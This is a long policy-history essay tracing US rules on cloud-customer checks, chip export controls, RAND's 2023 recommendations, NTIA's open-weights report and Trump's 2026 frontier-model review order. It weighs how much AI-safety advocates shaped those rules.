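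The part on AI training was less finished because BIS had not settled the technical conditions that would make a model reportable. It planned to publish them later, perhaps as an amount of training compute. Its draft definition included models that could help find software vulnerabilities, trick people into giving up access, choose targets or spread disinformation.

A cloud company would have broken the rule by failing to report a training run that it knew or should have known about. BIS asked the public which "red flags" should create a presumption that a foreign customer was training a model covered by the rule. The number of chips rented and the length of the rental would have been natural candidates, because a cloud company needs both to bill the customer.

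Some commenters in 2021 had objected that skilled hackers could get around identity verification, and others had warned that foreign customers would take their business to companies outside the United States. Both objections are serious for a server rented for a few dollars but much weaker for a training run costing tens of millions, because a false identity is harder to keep up at that price and few foreign providers could have supplied a comparable cluster. The AI reports might therefore have been easier to enforce than the older rule they were attached to.

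BIS seems never to have finished either part of the rule. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, still listed it as proposed when the editors collected the text in March 2025. By then Trump had revoked Biden's order, including its instruction to collect reports on AI training. His own 2021 order remained in place, so Commerce could have gone ahead with the identity checks alone.

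### Remote access in the chip rules of 2025 and 2026

Export controls later addressed the concern about foreigners renting American computing power. A week before leaving office, the Biden administration announced its AI Diffusion Rule. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the rule required licenses to export advanced chips anywhere in the world and to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) explains that a cloud provider could in some cases be aiding a violation, and should then ask whether its customer intended to export the model.

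Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to GAO, the auditing arm of Congress. That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Officials then drafted their own rule, which would have required American approval for AI chip exports worldwide, but withdrew it in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

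Narrower measures lasted. For some chip exports, a January 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required the buyer to screen its customers to prevent unauthorized remote access. The license applicant also had to list remote users who were in China or several other countries, or whose parent companies were there. In May, BIS confirmed that a license requirement dating from November 2023 still applied to chips for Chinese-headquartered companies wherever they operated, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). That requirement covered chips the companies obtained, so they could still rent access to chips.

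The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dealt directly with rented computing power in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November. Anyone exporting advanced chips to a data center needs a license if they know it will supply significant computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or another listed country. Data centers that were already supplying such companies have 90 days to get a license or "face future export restrictions". BIS exempted the systems that online retailers and social media companies use to recommend products and posts. The rule also formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

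"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it uses. An H100 has about 16,000 units, so the limit equals roughly 750 H100s, which is less than 1 percent of the capacity in Biden's cluster threshold.

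The 2026 rule avoids several weaknesses of the 2023 order. An H100 gets about the same score with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, because its speed doubles when the bit length halves. Data centers that work together as a single unit count as one, so a customer cannot stay under the limit by splitting its work between buildings. The rule also focuses on the ultimate parent company, which addresses the problem of the Delaware subsidiary. But it applies to chips abroad, so it does not replace the reports that American cloud companies would have made about foreign customers using data centers in the United States.

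### Which provision depended on compute governance

Identity checks on foreign cloud customers have the strongest independent precedent of any frontier-model provision. President Trump, a Republican, had ordered them because of hacking, Commerce had already asked for comments, and the drafters copied the list of records from his order. Even without RAND and the rest of the AI safety community, the government would still have had an unfinished rule. Alstott's recommendation of customer checks came more than two and a half years after Trump's order, so its resemblance to Section 4.2(d) is very weak evidence of RAND's influence.

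For reporting foreign training runs, Trump's order supplied the legal basis, the definitions and the system for dealing with resellers, but it gave no reason to single out customers who were training large models. Singling them out depended on the belief that it makes sense for a government to monitor computing power. Ben Buchanan and the other officials behind the chip controls already believed this, and renting computing power was a loophole in their policy. They would probably have asked for something like Section 4.2(c) even without RAND, perhaps aimed more narrowly at China.

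The later chip rules support the same conclusion. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the November rule, in an administration that had revoked Biden's order. But by 2026 the importance of computing power was widely recognized in Washington, so the rule is only modest evidence of what officials would have done three years earlier.

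Cluster reporting depended most on compute-governance ideas. The Defense Production Act gave officials a familiar way to ask about industrial capacity, but nothing in Commerce's earlier surveys or Trump's order would have led them to ask American companies where their AI chips were. Matheny had publicly proposed such reporting twice by June 2023. Buchanan's group might have thought of it too, since people who had spent years on China's access to chips could easily wonder how many the United States had. But competition with China is a weaker reason to count American clusters than to watch foreign customers, and the Trump administration, which cared a great deal about that competition, let the cluster reports lapse.

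## RAND's recommendations that the order weakened or left out

RAND's Jeff Alstott gave a Senate subcommittee six recommendations on 19 September 2023, the first of which included cluster reporting. A year later Senator Ted Cruz wrote in the Senate Commerce Committee letter that the order "captures all six". His only support is a footnote that cites both the testimony and the order but doesn't match any recommendation to a clause.

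### The six recommendations and the order

The table compares Alstott's recommendations with the White House text. "Weakened" means the order set a milder duty or applied it to fewer people, and "absent" means it set no such duty.

| What Alstott recommended | What the order did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Owners of clusters with more than 10,000 advanced chips report them, secure them and check the identity of anyone running a very large computation | Required reports, at a threshold about ten times higher. Called for identity checks on foreign cloud customers only. Set no security rule | Weakened |
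| 2. Frontier developers and those who run their hardware follow security procedures during and after training | Required developers to report what protections they had | Weakened |
| 3. Independent assessors review frontier models before, during and after training, and unsafe models can be held back | Required developers to report the results of their own tests. Asked for advice on regulating models that could help people make weapons | Absent |
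| 4. A safe harbor lets companies and agencies share safety and security problems | Contained nothing equivalent for frontier models | Absent |
| 5. Sellers of gene synthesis services and devices check their customers' identities | Created a voluntary framework that includes customer screening. Recipients of federal life-science funding would have to use suppliers that followed it | Weakened |
| 6. Suppliers screen all synthetic genetic material above a set length, such as 50 base pairs, for dangerous sequences | Included sequence screening in the same framework, with the same funding condition and no set length | Weakened |

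The order therefore weakened four recommendations, left out two and adopted none in full. Cruz could fairly have said that the order covered most of the same subjects as RAND's recommendations, but that overlap is much weaker evidence of RAND's influence. In the three recommendations about frontier models and clusters, the White House mostly kept the parts that would give the government information and dropped the parts that would have made American companies change their behavior.

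The six recommendations also leave out something RAND wanted, the advance reports of training runs that Jason Matheny had proposed to Congress.

### Independent assessment and approval

Alstott's third and most ambitious recommendation was that assessors study a model's risks before training, test it at regular intervals during training and review it before release. A model that failed could be held back until its developer fixed the problem. Alstott argued that this would save companies time and money, because safety problems cost less to fix when developers find them early.

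He compared the system to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches. In the hearing transcript, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023), he said regulators only need to refuse launches aimed at people's houses, which doesn't require a theory of the responsible rocket. He said the government could likewise check certain models and give each "a green light or a red light".

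The order did not require outside assessors or government approval. Section 10.1 mentions independent evaluation, but only for the government's own purchases. The White House wanted officials to recommend that agencies get independent checks of AI vendors' claims about their products.

For weapons risks, at least, Biden postponed a decision on stronger rules rather than rejecting them. Section 4.4(a) gave the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to report on models that might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The White House asked for recommendations on regulating "the training, deployment, publication, or use of these models", including requirements for safety evaluations. Those are nearly the same stages that Alstott's proposal covered.

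Postponement was easy to defend in 2023 because nobody could calculate in advance how an AI model would behave. Alstott himself wrote that the science of testing powerful AI for dangerous capabilities was still in its infancy. He told the senators that RAND had not finished an experiment comparing how quickly teams could design a biological weapon with and without AI. Dewey Murdick, then the head of CSET, testified beside him and doubted that chatbots made much difference, because information about pathogens was already easy to get. According to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee transcript, Murdick wanted the government to start by collecting reports of harm and then expand in small steps. Alstott and Murdick gave Congress different advice, although Open Philanthropy had funded both RAND and CSET.

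The argument for acting sooner is that an approval system takes years to build, so a government that waits for proof of danger may not have one in time. The immediate burden would also have been small. At Alstott's threshold of 10^26 operations, the system would have affected only companies planning or carrying out training runs of that size, and it would probably have delayed no releases while the order was in force.

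The Stanford law professor Daniel Ho (2023) raised a broader objection to licensing. He told a House committee in December that the government should not use licenses to restrict the development of general-purpose models, and he rejected the view that only a few well-equipped companies should build them. Alstott did not propose to limit the number of developers, but his proposal would have given a company that had already passed several reviews an advantage over a newcomer.

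Since then, proposals for mandatory testing have often left out the power to block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework under which CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, would have to evaluate frontier models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the center missed its deadline. The institute concluded that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's staff and tools. It also questioned the plan to rely on a new industry of private assessors, because there are only about five frontier developers and government assessors might be faster and more independent. Alstott had not said who his assessors would be.

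### Mandatory security and the safe harbor

The second recommendation would have required frontier developers to protect their models from theft and leaks. Alstott wanted this requirement to cover both the people handling the code and those handling the hardware, who may work for a separate cloud company. Under the order's reporting rule, the government would learn about a cloud company's defenses mainly from the developer's description.

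Alstott's fourth recommendation was a safe harbor, a rule that protects people from legal penalties if they meet certain conditions. A company that warns its rivals about a dangerous flaw may worry that regulators will treat the warning as illegal cooperation, and one that warns the government may worry that the warning will be used against it in a lawsuit. Alstott did not specify which of these risks the protection should cover. In April, Luke Muehlhauser (2023) had made a more precise proposal in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, a narrow exemption from antitrust rules for joint work on AI safety and security. He worked at Open Philanthropy and sat on Anthropic's board, unpaid and without shares, but he presented the ideas as his personal views.

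Several parts of the order come close to a safe harbor without providing one:

- Section 8(b)(iv) set up a program to record clinical errors caused by AI in healthcare and share the lessons with hospitals and other providers. It had nothing to do with frontier models.
- Section 4.3 created a board of outside experts to advise the government and operators of critical infrastructure on AI security and incidents. Its members could give advice, but the order promised no protection to a company that reported a problem.
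- Section 5.2(d) told Homeland Security to collect reports of AI-related theft of intellectual property. Stolen model weights might have qualified, but a model that behaved dangerously would not.

The Defense Production Act's confidentiality rules provided part of what Alstott wanted, but they covered only what a company told the Commerce Department. They did not help companies share information with one another, as the companies had promised to do in July 2023. The safe harbor is the clearest counterexample to Cruz's claim, because the order neither created one nor asked an agency to study the idea. Part of the idea returned in June 2026, when a new executive order called for a clearinghouse on AI and cybersecurity, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*.

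### Open weights

Alstott's third recommendation would have covered open weights, though none of his six mentions them by name. It called for assessors to judge, before release, whether "the AI or its proliferation" threatened national security. The timing mattered, he explained, because once a developer publishes a model in full, "proliferation essentially cannot be stopped".

Section 4.6 of the order only told the Commerce Department to consult the public and report to the president. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the part of the department that advises on telecommunications and internet policy, did this work. It asked for comments in February 2024, received 332 and held two public events. It published its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), that July.

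NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* summarizes the three policies the agency considered: restricting open weights, monitoring them and preparing to act, or accepting and even promoting them. NTIA chose monitoring. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions at the time or to conclude that they would never be appropriate. The announcement was more positive in tone, with NTIA's fact sheet (2024) describing the recommendations as supporting the wide availability of powerful models' key components.

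NTIA did not dispute Alstott's point about proliferation, and acknowledged that a developer who publishes weights cannot take them back or see how people use them. The French company Mistral, for example, had released a model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party can control it. But NTIA drew a different conclusion from this because it weighed the marginal risk of open weights against their benefits. Marginal risk is the danger that open weights add to what people can already do with closed models and other technology. The benefits included letting small companies and academics study advanced models and letting hospitals use them without sending patient data to a developer.

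NTIA's plan depended on what it called the "policymaking runway", the time between a leading closed model gaining an ability and open models catching up. If a closed model proved good at helping people make weapons, officials would have that long to decide whether to restrict open models. NTIA therefore wanted the government to encourage independent or official audits of the best closed models, and to require them "where authority exists". It listed licensing before release among the measures officials could consider later, if they had significant evidence of risk.

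An appendix shows how such a decision might work. Officials would ask how much training someone needs to make a weapon with a model's help, and how easily that person could buy the materials. If someone with a specialized master's degree could do it, and specialist suppliers sold the materials without legal restrictions, the government could restrict either certain models or the materials. If only people with doctorates could do it, and the law already strictly controlled the materials, the government might do nothing. Under an approval system focused on the model, officials could easily overlook the option of controlling the materials.

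NTIA admitted that under this plan, unless research and monitoring improved, evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might arrive only after someone had developed or released a dangerous model. It also said the government could not yet monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively. The plan would work only if the government first built that capacity and had enough time to use it.

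NTIA was further from the AI safety community on loss of control. In an endnote to its report, NTIA called the evasion of human control, the third danger in the order's definition, an "as-yet speculative risk" and said it could not yet discuss the risk in depth. Whoever got that concern into the definition had not made it a priority for NTIA.

### Why the stronger measures fell away

The best evidence suggests that the order did not let the government block the release of unsafe models because the president lacked the power to do so. Six weeks before the signing, Alstott, the main outside advocate of holding back such models, told senators that existing agencies could handle most uses of AI, such as self-driving cars and medical software. But if someone was about to release an AI that would predictably kill millions of people, he said, no part of government had clear authority to stop it,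 "and so that needs to be created". In the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee transcript, he suggested giving that authority to an independent agency, Homeland Security, Commerce or the Energy Department, and left the choice to Congress.

Congress was already discussing the idea. At a Senate hearing that summer, Senator Richard Blumenthal proposed a law that would license companies doing high-risk AI development and have independent parties test and audit their work (Digital Watch, *US Senate Hearing on Oversight of AI*). In his later account of the order, Ben Buchanan stressed the limits of the president's powers.

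The White House didn't object to mandates in general. Section 4.3 told senior officials to take steps toward making AI safety guidelines mandatory for critical infrastructure, such as power grids, where agencies already had regulatory powers. No agency had similar powers over frontier developers. Legal limits probably explain the missing safe harbor too, since a president cannot simply suspend antitrust law or stop private lawsuits, but the order could still have commissioned a study of one or asked Congress to create it.

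They also only partly explain the treatment of open weights. NTIA suggested that export control law might support some restrictions, but it did not examine the question in detail and noted that some commenters considered the publication of weights to be protected speech. The administration's January 2025 export controls covered the weights of closed models but not open ones.

There is less evidence that economic officials blocked stronger measures. Some had worried in Bruce Reed's meetings that a patchwork of national rules would stifle American companies. A strict licensing system would also be hard to reconcile with the order's principles, which include dealing with AI's risks "without unduly reducing its benefits" and keeping the market open to small developers. But no published account describes an economic official rejecting such a system in 2023.

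Resistance from the companies in 2023 is also hard to document. Sam Altman of OpenAI supported licensing before a Senate subcommittee that May, as CNAS (2023) noted. The leading developers moved away from their earlier support for regulation during 2024, too late to affect the order, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Star Spangled AI*. Companies that supported licensing in public could still have resisted the details in private, and those that published their weights had more to lose than OpenAI. In 2026, when a Trump official suggested approving AI models the way the government approves medicines, the technology industry and other White House officials pushed back, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. Similar resistance in 2023 is plausible, but the 2026 dispute took place under a different president and after the companies had changed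 their position.

Finally, RAND may never have expected the order to include these measures. Alstott was speaking to Congress, which could create new powers, and he presented his recommendations as things the federal government "could" do. He may have given the White House a shorter list that fitted its existing powers. Without RAND's drafts, it is unclear whether officials refused a request for an approval system or never received one.

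An advocate might have wanted much more than Alstott requested. Muehlhauser favored licenses for both large clusters and frontier models, legal liability for developers and a way to shut down large training runs in an emergency. He warned that some of his ideas were more politically realistic than others, without saying which. Alstott did not ask for licenses, liability or emergency shutdowns by name, although his proposed power to hold back unsafe models would have worked much like a license. His list looks more like a moderate program for Congress than an opening bid meant to be cut down.

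### Unmet requests as evidence of influence

If RAND did ask the White House for these measures, their absence from the order shows that officials did not simply copy its proposals, which counts against the strongest version of Cruz's charge. It shows less about how persuasive RAND was, and the request for Homeland Security's advice suggests that someone in the White House took the argument for stronger rules seriously. Officials could also have rejected an approval system and still have taken from RAND the idea of asking for training plans in advance.

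The order could still have been a success for the AI safety community even though it left out the strongest measures. Muehlhauser wanted the government to both track and license frontier models, and thought that security rules would be hard to apply without both. He also cared more about being able to slow AI progress at a dangerous moment later than about slowing it in 2023. Someone with those priorities would value mandatory reporting even without licensing, because a later government could build on it.

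Ambitious requests can also affect a decision without being granted. A duty to fill in a questionnaire looks modest next to a proposal to hold back unsafe models, and officials who wanted to do something may have found the questionnaire easier to defend. There is no direct evidence that this happened in 2023, and showing it would require records of the options officials considered and the order in which they dropped them.

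## A comparison case: the Trump administration's frontier-model order of June 2026

A later order is a partial test of how much the 2023 rules depended on the advisers who drafted them. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which deals with the security risks of frontier models. Bruce Reed and Ben Buchanan had left the White House by then, and the new officials had come into office opposed to Biden's approach. If those officials still wrote similar rules, the 2023 drafters seem less necessary to the content of the earlier order.

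### The revocation

Trump gave no reason specific to AI when he revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, so the evidence for his reasons comes from what he and his officials said at other times. During the campaign he promised to "repeal Joe Biden's dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation", as quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. When he signed the 2026 order, the White House called Biden's policy top-down and said Trump worked "hand-in-hand with American industry", according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*.

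These are objections to regulation in general and don't explain what was wrong with asking a few large companies to report on training and testing. The administration also kept the government's testing center, which it renamed CAISI.

The Trump administration was more selective about people. Elizabeth Kelly, who had worked on the 2023 order and then run the center, stepped down soon after the inauguration and later joined Anthropic. In the spring of 2026 Collin Burns, a former member of Anthropic's technical staff, lasted only days as head of CAISI. According to Goldman, unnamed officials told reporters that nobody had informed them of his appointment. His replacement, Chris Fall, had served in the Energy Department during Trump's first term. Former Anthropic staff were evidently not welcome in the job, which makes the 2026 order a better test of safety advocates' influence.

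### Mythos and the argument over vetting

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that it said could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access only to selected partners. OpenAI soon had a model with similar abilities and restricted access to it too. According to CSIS, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the chair of the Federal Reserve called an urgent meeting with financial executives to work out what Mythos meant for their industry.

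Officials then discussed stronger measures than they eventually adopted. One plan would have required the Pentagon to test models before federal, state and local governments used them, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). On 5 May CAISI announced its latest testing agreements. According to NIST (2026), developers often gave the center models with reduced or removed safeguards so that evaluators could thoroughly examine the models' dangerous abilities.

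The next day Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said on television that future models should reach the public only "after they've been proven safe — just like an FDA drug". That is close to the approval system that RAND's Jeff Alstott had recommended to the Senate in 2023, and goes well beyond anything in Biden's order. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, responded on social media that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers" (Kahn, 2026, *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*). Agencies were also competing for the work. The Commerce Department wanted to keep leading model evaluation through CAISI, the intelligence agencies wanted to do it themselves, and Bessent was already running much of the response to Mythos.

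### The cancelled signing

The White House invited the leaders of five AI companies to a signing ceremony on 21 May, then called it off about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who had left his post as Trump's AI adviser in March, telephoned the president that morning without telling the officials who had prepared the order. Trump then told reporters that the order might get in the way of America's lead over China. An unnamed source said that Trump hated regulation and that the order was "just something doomers wanted".

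Kahn reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies build competing models, made similar calls. Sacks had attended briefings on the order that week and reportedly said he would not oppose it. He now feared that voluntary vetting would become licensing in practice and that a later administration could easily make it mandatory.

Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, had both indicated that they favored the voluntary system. Part of Trump's own movement wanted to go further. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump loyalists signed a letter that week, organized by a conservative group called Humans First, urging him to test and approve powerful models before release. A poll by the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, found that 79 percent of Republican voters favored testing before release and 87 percent favored giving the government power to block dangerous models. The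 institute campaigns for such rules, so its poll is weak evidence of how much voters care about them, but the Bannon letter shows that demand for mandatory testing had spread far beyond effective altruism.

Trump signed a revised version twelve days later. Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine found only one substantive difference from the cancelled draft, which was that the government would get 30 days of early access instead of 90. Ninety days is a long time in this industry; Neil Chilson, who had criticized Biden's order before Congress, pointed out that companies had recently released six models in three months. But both versions were voluntary, so the lobbying shortened the review without changing its legal character.

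### How Executive Order 14409 works

Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a review system.

The system starts with a classified benchmark that tests how well a model can carry out cyberattacks and related tasks. Officials choose a threshold, and a model that reaches it becomes a "covered frontier model". After consulting several other officials, the director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies.

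The rest of the system is voluntary. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on qualifies. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and help officials choose those partners. They would include operators of critical infrastructure, who could use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software before hackers had similar tools. Under the order's text, the 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public could wait longer than some news reports suggested when they described the period as a delay before public release.

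Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But Breaking Defense (2026) noted that the order directs the NSA to benchmark AI models whether or not companies share them, and to inform developers of the results only "as appropriate". The order also leaves open what happens if a company disputes the label, as Vivek Chilukuri observed in CNAS's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

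### The two orders compared

| | Frontier-model provisions, 2023 | Executive Order 14409, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A published figure for training compute, which companies can estimate before training | A classified cyber benchmark, which requires a model to test |
| Legal force | Compulsory reports under the Defense Production Act | Voluntary access, with no compulsory reports |
| Risks covered | Biological and other weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control | Cyberattacks |
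| Agency in charge | Commerce, with testing guidelines from NIST | Treasury, the NSA and CISA, with the NSA director deciding which models count |
| What the government receives | Companies' accounts of their training plans, security and test results | The model itself, for up to 30 days |
| Public disclosure | Thresholds and draft reporting rules public, companies' answers confidential | Benchmark and threshold classified, framework unpublished |

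The difference in what triggers the two orders' rules matters most for judging RAND's influence. Jason Matheny had asked Congress to require reports on training runs above a compute threshold, and the Trump administration used neither the threshold nor the reports. Its officials began with a model that could break into computers and wrote a test for that ability. The test gives no warning of a training run, and Tech Policy Press argues that, like a compute threshold, it should serve only as a first screen.

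Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have imposed licensing, because the order cites no statute that would permit it. But this does not explain the absence of mandatory reports, because the Defense Production Act was still in force in June 2026. Trump's officials had much the same legal authority to collect information as Biden's, and chose not to use it.

The 2026 order is also much narrower. It adds nothing on biological or chemical weapons, self-replication or deception, though the government still looks at biological and chemical weapons under CAISI's agreements with developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. James Sanders noted for CNAS that the order also covers only models that a company plans to release. A developer could use a more powerful model internally, for instance to speed up its own research, without coming under the framework. Biden's reporting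 requirement applied to training, so it would have covered such a model.

CAISI was the obvious agency to run the new system, and Daniel Remler of CNAS called its absence from the leadership "a mystery". But there was a reasonable case for the NSA. Kahn pointed out that CAISI's experts do not necessarily have access to classified information or the most advanced hacking methods. A White House worried mainly about cyberattacks would naturally turn to the agency that knows most about them. Choosing the NSA meant less openness, however. Gizmodo reported that CAISI had shared information about models' abilities with the public, and that a White House directive in June curbed CAISI's work.

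The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that some tasks in the 2026 order resemble tasks in Biden's, but it did not list them or suggest that anyone had copied them. Both orders told agencies to assess what frontier models could do, to use AI to find flaws in government software and to hire more specialists. Only the assessments belong to the disputed part of Biden's order. Any administration worried about its computer systems might have ordered the other two, so they are weak evidence about influence in 2023. The same report describes a shift from safety, such as making AI act in line with human values, to security, such as protecting systems from attack.

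### From voluntary review to control over releases

The order was voluntary, but on 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, called this a chaotic ban on foreigners' use of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's public version of Mythos. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog questioned the legal basis for the controls. The export category that would have covered model weights came from Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration had already abandoned.

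Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to limit the release. The administration cleared the model for broad release in early July. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, concluded that Trump had in effect created a licensing system, and that Biden's rules for AI and cloud companies had been small by comparison. Though a critic of the administration, the center acknowledged that another president might have taken similar action against Mythos.

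Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. They would not publish it, although the order classifies only the benchmarking process. An official argued in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) that the administration did not have to publish every unclassified document. Fortune (2026) reported that White House staff went through the document on 4 August with a group of companies, which agreed to the arrangement. People outside the group do not know the threshold or who the trusted partners are.

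By September the secrecy had brought some of Trump's critics and supporters together in a coalition from the left and right that wanted the framework published, according to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. She thought the arrangement favored the large companies that had read the rules, and open-source developers had mostly been left out of the preview. Senator Cruz had also accused Biden's order of protecting established companies, but that order's thresholds were public. The administration had still not released the framework in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what remained unknown about it.

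The most recent account suggests even closer control. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported on 6 December that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models" and likened the NSA's reviews to "a secret regulatory regime". He did not name the models or say what a rejection involved, so it is unclear whether officials gave orders or made requests that companies thought unwise to refuse. The NSA had also become alarmed by AI companies' progress on the mathematics behind encryption, and the administration asked the companies to pause that work. Trump has since put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Task Force".

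If VandeHei is right, the government now holds back models it considers unsafe, as Alstott wanted in 2023. But Alstott had asked for independent assessors and for Congress to create the authority, and the Trump administration has acted without either.

### How much the comparison proves

The 2026 order is good evidence that a government can decide to test frontier models without sympathizing with the AI safety community. Trump had campaigned against Biden's order, and his administration had dismissed a former Anthropic employee from its testing center. It still asked for early access to new models within two months of seeing what Mythos could do. Neither Frazier and Rozenshtein nor Kahn mentions RAND in explaining how the order came about. Both accounts describe a Treasury secretary worried about Mythos, and Kahn's also describes intelligence agencies that wanted the testing work.

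The order's omissions are also suggestive. It has no advance notice of training, no reports on computing clusters and no tests for self-replication, which are the parts of Biden's order that are hardest to explain without the safety community. The administration did keep an interest in protecting models from theft. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum telling security agencies to help companies protect data centers and advanced AI, the Congressional Research Service noted. The memorandum relied on cooperation instead of mandatory reports. The continued interest in preventing theft fits the view that national security officials would have cared about model weights in 2023 whoever was advising them.

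However, the omissions are weaker evidence than they first appear. A president who cancelled a voluntary order because it might slow companies down was unlikely to sign a compulsory one. Biden's White House wanted binding rules, and it might have required reports on training even without RAND. Biden's officials would therefore probably have gone further on their own than the 2026 order does.

Trump's officials acted after a company had demonstrated the danger with a model that found serious flaws in every major operating system. Nobody could point to such a model in 2023, so Biden's officials acted on a forecast. This difference also limits the comparison, which can't show that Biden's officials would have acted without people around them who believed the forecast. If they would otherwise have waited for a demonstration, the safety community's main effect was to bring federal oversight of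 frontier models forward by about two and a half years.

The testing center and its practice of examining models before release dated from the Biden administration, and CSIS judged that the 2026 order mainly extended this practice to more agencies. Without the 2023 order and the institutions that grew up around it, Trump's officials would have had to create a review process from scratch during the alarm over Mythos. They might have managed, but perhaps with something cruder than a 30-day preview.

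Safety advocates were also still active in 2026. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) had commented on Biden's reporting rule, and *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, by Rosen and O’Brien, says that the 2026 order advanced several recommendations from the institute's memo on Mythos. That claim has the same weakness as Cruz's comparison of Alstott's testimony with the 2023 order, and a policy institute has reason to emphasize its successes. The institute's researchers also wanted the framework to cover biological weapons and models kept for internal use, but the order included neither.

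Anthropic, whose founders had long worried about catastrophic risks from AI, discovered what Mythos could do, warned the public and restricted access. So the event that changed the administration's mind came partly from the safety community, even though nobody from that community needed to be in the White House. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable, according to tests by OpenAI and the British government that Kahn cites, so officials would probably have faced the same problem soon afterward even without Anthropic. They might have learned of it from a less forthcoming company, or from an attack.
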